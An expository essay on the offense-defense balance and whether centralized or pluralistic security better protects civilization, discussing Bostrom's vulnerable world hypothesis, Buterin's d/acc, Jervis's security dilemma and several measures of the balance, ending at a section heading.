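# Offense, Defense and the Choice Between Centralized and Pluralistic Security for Civilization

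## The question and the ideas it rests on

The offense-defense balance is a rough measure of how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Strategists first used the idea for armies and borders. Writers on the long-term future now apply it to civilization as a whole, where it bears on whether humanity can stay safe while many independent states, companies and people hold power, or whether one authority must be able to watch and stop all of them.

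Whether a centralized or a pluralistic political order looks safer depends on whether attack or protection is easier. If attack is much easier, any one of many free actors could ruin the rest, and a strong central authority seems necessary for survival. If protection is easier, people could be safe without such an authority, which then looks both needless and dangerous because nobody could remove it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the case for worldwide surveillance and global governance in a world where destruction becomes easy. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a programmer best known as a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued for making protection easy instead, without giving central authorities more power.

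Bostrom and Buterin agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Buterin holds that free and decentralized political structures do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Both think a large advantage for attackers is bad for a free world. Buterin predicts what happens to free societies under that condition, while Bostrom's claim is about what civilization would need to survive it.

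"Centralized security" here means safety provided by one authority that can watch and stop any actor in the world. "Pluralistic security" means safety among many independent actors, none of whom can command all the others.

### The balance in plain terms

The idea comes from international relations theory. In the 1970s, scholars such as Robert Jervis and George Quester asked whether it was easier for a state to take territory or to hold it, and how this affected war and peace. When attacking is easier, even a government that wants only to be left alone has reason to arm heavily and perhaps to strike early, because waiting is dangerous. Its preparations then alarm its neighbors, who reason in the same way.

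That theory dealt with a modest number of governments, each with a territory to lose. Later writers applied it to individuals, software and pathogens, and the difference matters. International relations scholars use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom adds a second kind, below the state. Even well-run states cannot fully control the people inside them, which is why murder continues in countries whose governments try hard to prevent it. Societies can live with this gap as long as one murderer can kill only a few people, but not if the same person could destroy a city.

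"Balance" covers at least two quantities: how hard it is to get a weapon, and how hard it is to stop the weapon once someone uses it. Bostrom allows that no technology may ever protect cities against nuclear explosions, which favors the attacker. Yet a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, and in 2019 he counted only nine states with nuclear weapons. These weapons are offense-dominant when judged by what happens after launch, but may not be when judged by how few can build them. Writers disagree about which quantity the term should cover. In the loose sense, offense dominance means that ruinous harm is much easier to cause than to prevent, and defense dominance means the reverse.

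### From an attacker's advantage to a central authority

The inference from offense dominance to centralized security runs in four steps.

1. Some technology lets an attacker do ruinous harm more cheaply than anyone can prevent it.
2. Among many free actors, someone will do it.
3. So somebody must control either the actors or the technology.
4. Only a central authority can do that.

Bostrom provides material for every step, though he does not assert the first. He leaves open whether such a technology lies ahead, and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

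In step 1, civilization can be ruined by one attack or by many, and the more damage each attack does, the fewer it takes. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who can build one small nuclear device in a year of work. Most cities would probably escape. He then imagines that the same team, with the same year of work, can make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. In that world he expects civilization to fall within a few years.

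Step 2 rests largely on numbers. If *n* people can carry out an attack and each has an independent probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice. If *p* is exactly one in a million, the chance of an attack is about 1 percent with ten thousand capable people, 63 percent with a million, and over 99 percent with five million. Nobody has measured *p*, and the assumption of independence is generous, since one spectacular attack may well inspire imitators. But the formula shows why the spread of a capability can matter more than the decency of the average person who has it.

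Attackers can also have ordinary motives. Bostrom describes two nuclear powers with arsenals so vulnerable that whichever strikes first escapes relatively unscathed. Fear alone could then start a war that neither government wanted. This argument is close to the one that theorists made about states in the 1970s.

Step 3 follows only if there is no other solution. One could try to change what people want, but Bostrom points out that where a single attacker is enough, reducing the number of would-be destroyers does little unless it falls to zero. Threatening punishment doesn't deter people who are ready to die. Controlling the technology is hard when its ingredients are everywhere. Halting all technological development would require nearly ending invention worldwide, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. He is much more favorable to giving up particular dangerous lines of research, though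 a discovery suppressed in one laboratory may be made in another.

Step 4 calls for a *central* authority because one country's failure to police itself may be enough to cause devastation. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that polices its own laboratories perfectly is still exposed to every country that does not. A state might refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. Bostrom concludes that the rest of the world could not accept the refusal, so someone would have to be able to overrule it. He leaves open whether that would be powerful multilateral institutions or one dominant superpower, since either could prevent devastation.

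### Which step each position denies

Buterin, who favors decentralized defense, denies that step 1 is fixed. The balance depends partly on what people build, and they can choose to build things that protect. His program, d/acc, includes indoor air filtering, cheap tests for airborne viruses, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could produce from open instructions. None of these requires monitoring the whole population. But the approach works only if good protection against the worst weapons is physically possible and is ready before the weapons are.

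Defenders of deterrence reject step 2 for states. A government has a population and territory to lose, so attacking is close to suicidal if the victim can still strike back. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate by the mid-1960s, and that this made the Cold War more stable. But he argues that deterrence would not stop the apocalyptic residual, who would attack even if they were certain to be caught. Defenders of deterrence therefore need another answer to step 2 for individuals and small groups.

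A partitioned architecture narrows step 4 by centralizing control only over technologies in which offense wins and leaving control over everything else dispersed. Some of Bostrom's own proposals resemble this, such as having a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service so that not everyone can own a synthesis machine. He considers such measures partial and perhaps temporary, because the next dangerous invention may come from a field outside central control. Whether partition can last depends on whether dangerous technologies can be separated from useful ones.

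One can also accept all four steps and still reject centralized security. Even if only a central authority could prevent a certain kind of ruin, as the argument concludes, the authority might be just as dangerous as what it prevents. Buterin holds that the center is often itself the source of risk. He thinks that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, which remains contested, and he faults the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. Bostrom offers the danger of easy destruction as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and says that a full judgment would have to weigh it against others.

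Each camp accepts some of the other's ideas. Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against, which is also a large part of Buterin's program. Buterin says he would support a capability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years if he became convinced that legal liability was too weak a check on artificial intelligence.

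### Singletons and pluralistic orders

The discussion's most general term for a unified world, "singleton", comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

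A singleton can take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom also includes a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behavior across the world, it counts as a singleton even without a ruler or a capital city. A singleton may also contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

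All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but each party has reason to break it. Their weakness, Bostrom writes, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, better-run rivals can overtake it, and reformers at home can cite those rivals' success. Nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it in these ways. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might reduce this risk by deliberately preserving different societies within it.

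In a pluralistic order, no single agency stands above the rest. Such an order can have laws, and not every part of it has to be free. A world of many states is pluralistic even if some of them are tyrannies.

Singleton and centralized security overlap but are not the same. The self-enforcing moral code could unify the world with no authority watching everybody. Conversely, the global governance that Bostrom's 2019 argument gives a reason to build needs to prevent only the coordination failures that would devastate civilization. It could leave states to quarrel over much else, so it might never acquire the control over taxation and territory that he had earlier listed among a singleton's powers. Someone who objects to world government in general may be objecting to more than the four-step argument requires.

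### Technological maturity and lock-in

The balance between offense and defense can change with each new invention. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy means of mass destruction, and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or the means of attack is lost. If every vulnerability eventually closed, civilization would only need to survive the dangerous intervals. Delaying a weapon by even a month would have some value if each month without a defense carried a significant risk.

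Some vulnerabilities may be permanent. Bostrom defines technological maturity as the attainment of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. At that stage people have developed nearly every important capability that physics allows, so they can't expect to discover a new defense. The next invention would not overturn the balance between offense and defense at that stage, called the mature balance. If it favors destruction, he writes, developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology is not a solution on its own.

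A civilization that faces a constant 1 percent chance of ruin each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. A smaller constant risk only delays ruin. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, a civilization must reduce the yearly risk toward zero fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite sum. A pluralistic world under permanent offense dominance would need some way to do that. If the balance favors defense once technology matures, the danger lies mainly in the transition, and any central control might be needed only temporarily.

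The difficulty with "only for a time" is lock-in, a state of affairs that can no longer be changed from inside or outside. Bostrom thought a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin reached a similar fear from the history of empires. Distance and limited attention used to restrain even despotic rulers, so their opponents could regroup somewhere remote. Modern transport weakened the limit of distance, and artificial intelligence may remove the limit of attention. A totalitarian regime could then stay "locked in" forever. In his later essay, he connects this danger to the offense-defense balance, because where offense has the advantage, someone can present himself as the protector and then remain at the top permanently.

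Lock-in can happen without a central authority. Human extinction, which the four-step argument is meant to avoid, would be the most complete case. Lock-in could also occur in a world with strong defenses, if each of many independent powers were secure against every outsider and a cruel government were as hard to remove as a decent one.

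## What "offense-dominant" can mean, and what each meaning asks of government

The argument for a central authority assumes a technology that lets an attacker do ruinous harm more cheaply than anyone can prevent it. Cost is only one way to compare attack with protection. Strategists have also compared striking first with waiting, and conquering a country with defending one. When civilization is at stake, it also matters how few people could ruin it and how much of the damage would be permanent. A technology can favor attackers on one measure and defenders on another, and an attacker's advantage on each calls for a different remedy.

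### What attack costs compared with protection

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has spent $2 billion on its defenses and an invader would need $6 billion to overcome them, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the advantage. If the ratio is below 1, the invader can win while spending less than the defender.

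Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, had earlier framed this as a question of whether a state needs more or less than a dollar of defense to offset each extra dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. He thought the answer mattered most for arms races. For example, if each side can restore its safety by adding half of what the other last added, one dollar leads to 50 cents, then 25 cents, and the race never costs more than two dollars in total. If each side must add $1.50 for every dollar, the increases grow until one side runs out of money.

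Prices alone don't give the ratio. At the time of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, a missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about half a million, but one also has to know how many missiles it takes to stop a tank and what else the attacker brings. Early analyses of the war suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defender's advantage. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgment.

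Where protection is affordable, the remedy is to pay for it, and research can make it cheaper. Buterin's program is largely an attempt to lower the cost of defense relative to the cost of attack. A defender much richer than the attacker may be able to afford protection even when defense costs far more than attack. A state with ten thousand times a terrorist group's budget could spend $100 to counter each of the group's dollars and still use only 1 percent of its money. A state could not sustain that ratio against a rival state with an equal budget.

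### The reward for striking first

Jervis separated the question of cost from the question of whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) follows Glaser and Kaufmann in treating the second question as a different concept, and uses "balance" only for how much each side's investments achieve.

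Europe in 1914 shows how belief in a first-mover advantage affects military decisions. The armies believed that whoever moved first could push deep enough to disrupt the other side's mobilization, so each had a strong reason to hurry once war seemed likely. The navies did not believe this about war at sea, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in port. At the start of the war, each navy prepared to defend itself.

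Where a weapon is vulnerable also matters. A missile's owner has reason to fire it early if an enemy can destroy it on the ground, but not if it is vulnerable only in flight.

Destroying a city with nuclear weapons is far cheaper than shielding it, but an attacker gains nothing if the victim can still destroy the attacker in return. This measure therefore gives a different result from cost. Jervis called the situation "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". When he wrote, the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and both superpowers could be secure in this way at once. The remedy for a dangerous reward for striking first is therefore a retaliatory force that an enemy cannot destroy in a surprise attack.

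### Whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones

Jervis used the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Its severity depends partly on whether offense or defense has the advantage, and partly on whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would need to attack. Together, these two variables give four possible worlds.

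| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking may be their best protection. | The dilemma is milder. New arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from others. Jervis thought most periods of history came closest to this. |
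| **States can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

Europe before the First World War belongs in two of these cells because its leaders misjudged the balance. They thought that offense had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive arms, so they behaved much as people would in the most dangerous world. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been in the doubly stable world.

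His test for a purely defensive weapon is whether it can keep the enemy out of one's own territory without being able to enter the enemy's. A fixed fortress passes this test, but many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles cannot be fired until the other side's planes arrive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles covering the battlefield. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy cities in retaliation or an enemy's missiles in a first strike. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were of little use against other submarines, so each superpower could add more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

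Where states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, the remedy is arms control that bans or limits the weapons most useful for attack. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to defeat the American fleet far from home, while the lack of fortified bases made it harder for the Americans to attack Japan.

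Such treaties have been rare. Jervis suggests this may be because states are unwilling to guarantee one another's safety, or because the distinction is too hard to draw. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reports a further objection from "offensive realists", who believe that states always seek more power. They argue that an aggressor can deliberately buy arms that look defensive and later use them to attack.

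### How easy conquest is

Jervis used the original meaning, which is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, proposed measuring this by the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. Decisiveness matters too. Bismarck's wars in the nineteenth century were quick, relatively cheap and decisive, and many Europeans wrongly expected the next war to be the same.

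Conquest is different from destruction. Someone who releases a pathogen that kills billions does not gain control of anybody, whereas an invader wants the people and factories to survive so that it can use them.

When conquest is easy, small states can form alliances or accept a hegemon, a state strong enough to protect and restrain the others. Jervis observes that the easier it is to destroy a state, the more reason it has to join a larger and more secure unit. But if wars end within weeks, states have no time to find allies after fighting begins, so they must commit themselves in peacetime. Jervis expects this to divide them into two tense camps.

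Easy conquest may also lead to centralization that nobody chose. Lynn-Jones (2001) notes in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that scholars have used the offense-defense balance to explain the number and size of states. If conquest became easy everywhere, the winner might end up ruling the whole world. That would be a prediction, not a defense of the outcome. In the model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states fare worst at an intermediate offensive advantage, so the danger to them does not always grow as attack gets easier.

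### The smallest group that can do ruinous harm

Another definition is based on the smallest group that could do ruinous harm despite existing protection, using resources it could plausibly obtain. A technology is offense-dominant in this sense if that group is small. Bostrom's imagined team of five people who can make a pathogen that kills billions is an extreme example.

Small groups are more numerous than large ones, so more of them may contain people willing to attack. They are also harder to discover. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a plot independently has a 5 percent chance of giving it away. A plot with one member then has a 5 percent chance of leaking, a plot with 20 has about a 64 percent chance, and a plot with 100 has more than a 99 percent chance. When an attack requires many helpers, that requirement therefore helps protect society even without universal surveillance.

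Skill and access affect the size of the group of potential attackers. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders as distinct kinds of attackers of computer systems. Many thrill seekers have little technical skill but can use tools that others have published. An insider with modest ability can do great damage because an employer has already granted them access.

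In the older theory, Jervis thought that international life was less brutal than it might be partly because states, unlike people, are hard to destroy. States would lose that protection under this definition, if five people could destroy a nation.

This meaning calls for policing individuals, and it is the most direct basis for the case for surveillance. Treaties and secure retaliation can restrain governments, but they are not much use against an unknown individual. Better protection would still help, since it could raise the number of people an attack requires. But if protection is unavailable, someone must watch either the people or the materials they need. The cost ratio alone could not justify watching everybody, because if only nine governments could attack, inspectors could concentrate on those nine.

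### How much harm is permanent

The last measure is the share of the damage that remains after people have recovered as much as they can. Suppose two attacks each cause $10 billion in losses. One shuts down computers that engineers restore from backups within a week. The other kills thousands of people, and nearly all the important harm it causes is permanent.

Lohn notes that many writers think cyberattacks have so far had small, reversible effects. He adds that this view may understate the value of collecting secret information over a long period. Stealing a file, unlike deleting one, cannot be undone, because the thief still knows what it contains.

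If most of the harm is reversible, the remedy is recovery capacity: backups, spare parts, people who can make repairs, and stocks of food. This capacity may also make states calmer. Jervis argues that a state able to survive being cheated or surprised can wait for clearer evidence before it reacts, and need not match every increase in a rival's arms. But recovery has to be faster than the attacks. If a power grid takes a month to repair and someone can disable it every two weeks, the power stays off even though the damage is repairable. None of the harm from human extinction is reversible, because nobody would be left to recover.

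### One weapon on six measures

Nuclear weapons show how far the meanings can separate. The last column below describes them when both sides can retaliate after a surprise attack.

| Measure | Sign of an attacker's advantage | Remedy | Nuclear weapons with secure retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Attack costs less than the protection needed to stop it | Spending and research on protection | Strong advantage for the attacker |
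| Striking first | The side that moves first does better than the side that waits | Secure retaliation | No advantage |
| Telling arms apart | Protective weapons look like weapons for attack (this worsens an attacker's advantage but does not create one) | Arms control | Depends on the type of missile |
| Conquest | Armies can take territory quickly and cheaply | Alliances or a hegemon | Little advantage, because invasion risks retaliation |
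| Smallest group | A few people can do ruinous harm | Policing of individuals | Little advantage so far, because building a bomb is so hard |
| Permanence | Much of the harm remains after recovery | Recovery capacity | Strong advantage for the attacker |

The column for a pathogen of the kind Bostrom imagines would look different. The pathogen would be dangerous on the measures of cost, group size and permanence, but it would offer little reward for striking first in Jervis's sense, because releasing it would not disarm a rival who also had one.

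Remedies can also work against each other. The cost measure would count any cheap and effective missile shield over a country's cities as a gain, but a state whose cities are safe can attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis therefore writes that under deterrence the offensive weapons are those that provide defense. This complicates any program to make defense easier everywhere, because one-sided protection against missiles may threaten others in a way that protection against disease does not.

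### What happens when both sides invest more

Glaser and Kaufmann define their ratio relative to the forces the defender already has, so it may change as those forces grow. To study how, Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a function F(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. One of their measures divides *D* by the smallest *A* that achieves a chosen level of success. This inverts Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so a higher number favors the attacker. The other measure is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of *A* to *D*. Either measure can change when both sides double their spending.

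A wall along half a border is worth little because invaders can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications built before the Second World War, did not cover the route through Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that defense would have done notably better if France and Germany had each had twice the resources.

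In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points, and the defender spreads its troops evenly because it does not know which the attacker will choose. While the armies are small, the attacker can break through by massing its forces at a few points, and the breakthroughs at first get larger as the armies grow. But only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at one point. Once the defender has nearly that many at every point, the attacker can no longer outnumber it by enough to break through.

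They find the same pattern in software, where an attacker looks for flaws that the defender has not yet found. Let *N* be the number of flaws, and measure each side's effort by the number of flaws it can expect to find. The attacker can then expect to hold

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort, that comes to 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten.

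A related calculation gives the chance that the attacker holds at least one. It is an illustration, and does not come from Garfinkel and Dafoe. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw independently with probability *x*. The attacker has found a flaw that the defender has missed with probability *x*(1 − *x*). The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is

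1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))¹⁰.

The result is about 61 percent at *x* = 0.1, 94 percent at 0.5, 61 percent at 0.9, and 9.5 percent at 0.99. If a single flaw is enough for disaster, defenders have to find nearly all of them to be fairly safe. In a larger program with 1,000 flaws, an attacker would almost certainly hold at least one even at *x* = 0.99.

The advantage passes from offense to defense in this way only if fully covering a weak point stops attacks there and the defender can eventually cover every weak point. In software, defenders must also find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. It helps if both sides use similar tools, because they then find the same flaws and the defender can repair them.

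Missile defense probably does not follow the pattern. In one simple model, an attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship, the defender fires *D* interceptors, each interceptor stops its missile with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is *QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). Suppose every surviving missile hits, interceptors work half the time, and the defender fires two at each missile. Then an average of 2.5 missiles hit in an attack of 10, and 25 hit in an attack of 100. The larger attack leaves the ship much worse off, even though the same share of missiles gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the air with enough interceptors to close every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

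The remedy depends on which pattern applies. If defenders can eventually cover everything, a period of growing danger may be a reason to spend more to get through it quickly, perhaps with temporary controls on attackers. If they cannot, equal growth on both sides makes matters worse, and limiting the number of weapons is more useful. Scaling also complicates the idea of a mature balance, because the balance could still depend on how much each side spends even when nothing important is left to invent.

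### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Critics have argued for decades that the concept is too vague to use. Lynn-Jones reviewed the dispute and found problems with each leading definition. Van Evera's includes technology, military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy. Critics say that nobody can measure a balance with so many components, and that his theory's main prediction, that wars are more likely when conquest is easy, becomes true by definition. They also say that Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio mixes the balance with power and skill, and ignores how armies respond to each other in battle. Some researchers tested whether various definitions could explain the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars, and concluded that they could not.

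Lynn-Jones found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but still advised scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance. He preferred several theories, with separate balances for the world, a region or a pair of states. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly speak of "an" offense-defense balance, specific to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

Blagden defends a more limited role for the concept. He argues that states compete for many political reasons, which don't come from the balance of technology and geography. That balance affects whether a state that already has a motive to attack decides it can succeed with acceptable losses. The same reasoning can apply to individuals. An easy weapon need not make anyone want to destroy the world, but it could give the few who already want to the means to do it.

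Lohn collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defense does, and found the field too varied for one answer. Even published estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of about a million. He thinks defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers to ask which way AI will shift the present situation. He argues that the goal is to push further toward defense, whatever the starting point.

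These objections still leave room for narrower claims. One can specify the attacker, the form of attack, the type of harm and the protection in place, then ask whether the attack is likely to succeed and whether a new technology makes success more or less likely. The argument for surveillance requires only one technology with which a small group could do ruinous harm despite the available protection. It does not require an overall score for civilization, because good defenses against other technologies would not make up for that one.

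But answering Lohn's preferred question is not enough to choose between centralized and pluralistic security. Knowing the direction of change is enough to justify spending more on defense, but a government also needs to know whether the remaining danger is tolerable. If a new vaccine method means that causing a catastrophe takes at least ten people instead of one, the balance has moved toward defense, but the danger may still be intolerable.

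## Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance

Bostrom's threshold for judging whether a danger is tolerable is "civilizational devastation", which he defines as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

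Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the dangers of continuing as we are would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

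According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
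2. Limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems or protects global commons, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Under the hypothesis, a black ball devastates civilization by default only while these features persist, so changing one or more of them could prevent the disaster. Bostrom's argument is about which of them people could realistically change.

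### Four kinds of vulnerability

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one, a scenario he calls "easy nukes". Energy was never the main obstacle to building a real bomb. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost on the order of $50,000.

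Easy nukes are a type 1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can too easily cause mass destruction. The category covers both moderate harm that is extremely easy to cause and extreme harm that is moderately easy to cause. One person with a homemade bomb could not ruin civilization, but Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, without needing to coordinate.

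In a type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect, so neither side can count on being able to retaliate. He also imagines states going to war for profit if some new manufacturing technology made natural resources much more valuable.

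A Type 2b vulnerability does not require a powerful actor. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the world heads for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. Each driver contributes almost nothing to the warming but has a reason to keep driving.

Type 0 is devastation by accident. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 they predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

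If the wartime scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class that case as type 2a, because rivalry would have driven the decision. He reserves type 0 for cases in which even well-coordinated people would proceed because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

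| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What would stabilize the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few destructive people with an easy weapon | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Incentives for powerful actors to cause devastation | Safe first strike | Global governance |
| 2b | Incentives for very many actors to do slight damage | Worse global warming | Global governance, with closer policing in some cases |
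| 0 | A hidden risk in a technology that looks worthwhile | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" | More caution and study, if others do not then rush ahead |

### Why he sets other remedies aside

Bostrom wants a general ability to stabilize the world, including against dangers nobody has foreseen. He finds several other remedies useful but rejects them as general solutions.

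In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, secrecy is the first safeguard to fail. Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, and explaining it spreads the knowledge. A government could ban nuclear physics but could not fully explain the ban in public. Expelled students would work out the secret, spies would carry it abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves. Bostrom thinks censorship could, at best, delay the spread of the knowledge.

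Restricting materials works against real nuclear weapons because the fissile material they need is rare. It would be much harder to restrict the materials for a weapon made from glass, metal and batteries, because these are everywhere and some people would hide them before the police arrived.

Bostrom thinks giving up technology makes sense only for particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could make enriched uranium easier to produce. Slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for nuclear bombs being easier to build.

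Changing people's motives helps least against type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, within a range of *k* orders of magnitude that includes the residual's present size. Halving the residual then prevents disaster only if the required number lies between half its present size and its full size. The chance of that is log₁₀(2)/*k*, or about 0.3/*k*, which is 10 percent when *k* is 3 and 5 percent when *k* is 6. This fits Bostrom's estimate.

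For type 2b, he imagines an action that would save each person who took it a small share of their annual income but would devastate civilization if half the world did so. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many people. If people became altruistic enough to resist until the saving reached 2 percent, this would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 percent. Better motives offer more hope for type 2a, since only a few governments may need to change. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

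Deterrence cannot stop people who accept their own destruction. One actor's greater caution does little if others carry on as before, and risk assessment helps only if it leads to further measures. Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing within states and global governance between them.

### How reliable the police would have to be

Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual implies a demanding standard for the police. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. Suppose that each of them makes one attempt a year, that a single success is enough for devastation, and that each attempt independently has a probability *q* of getting past the police. The chance of at least one success in a year is

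1 − (1 − *q*)⁸⁰⁰⁰.

To keep the yearly risk below 1 percent, *q* must be below about 0.00000126, which means the police would have to stop all but about 1.3 of every million attempts. Even a yearly risk of 1 percent would be too high for a civilization that hopes to last for centuries.

The standard is looser when each attack does less damage. Police who stop 99.9 percent of the 8,000 attempts each year let eight through. Civilization is lost in the first year if each success releases a pathogen that could kill billions, but if each destroys one city, it takes about twelve and a half years for the world to lose a hundred cities.

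The result also depends heavily on how many would-be destroyers can act. If only one in a thousand had the skill and materials, there would be eight attempts a year, and the police could miss about one attempt in 800. Near-perfect policing is therefore necessary only if the technology is so easy that almost anyone could use it, or if the residual is much larger than Bostrom's minimum, and nobody has good evidence for either.

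### The High-tech Panopticon

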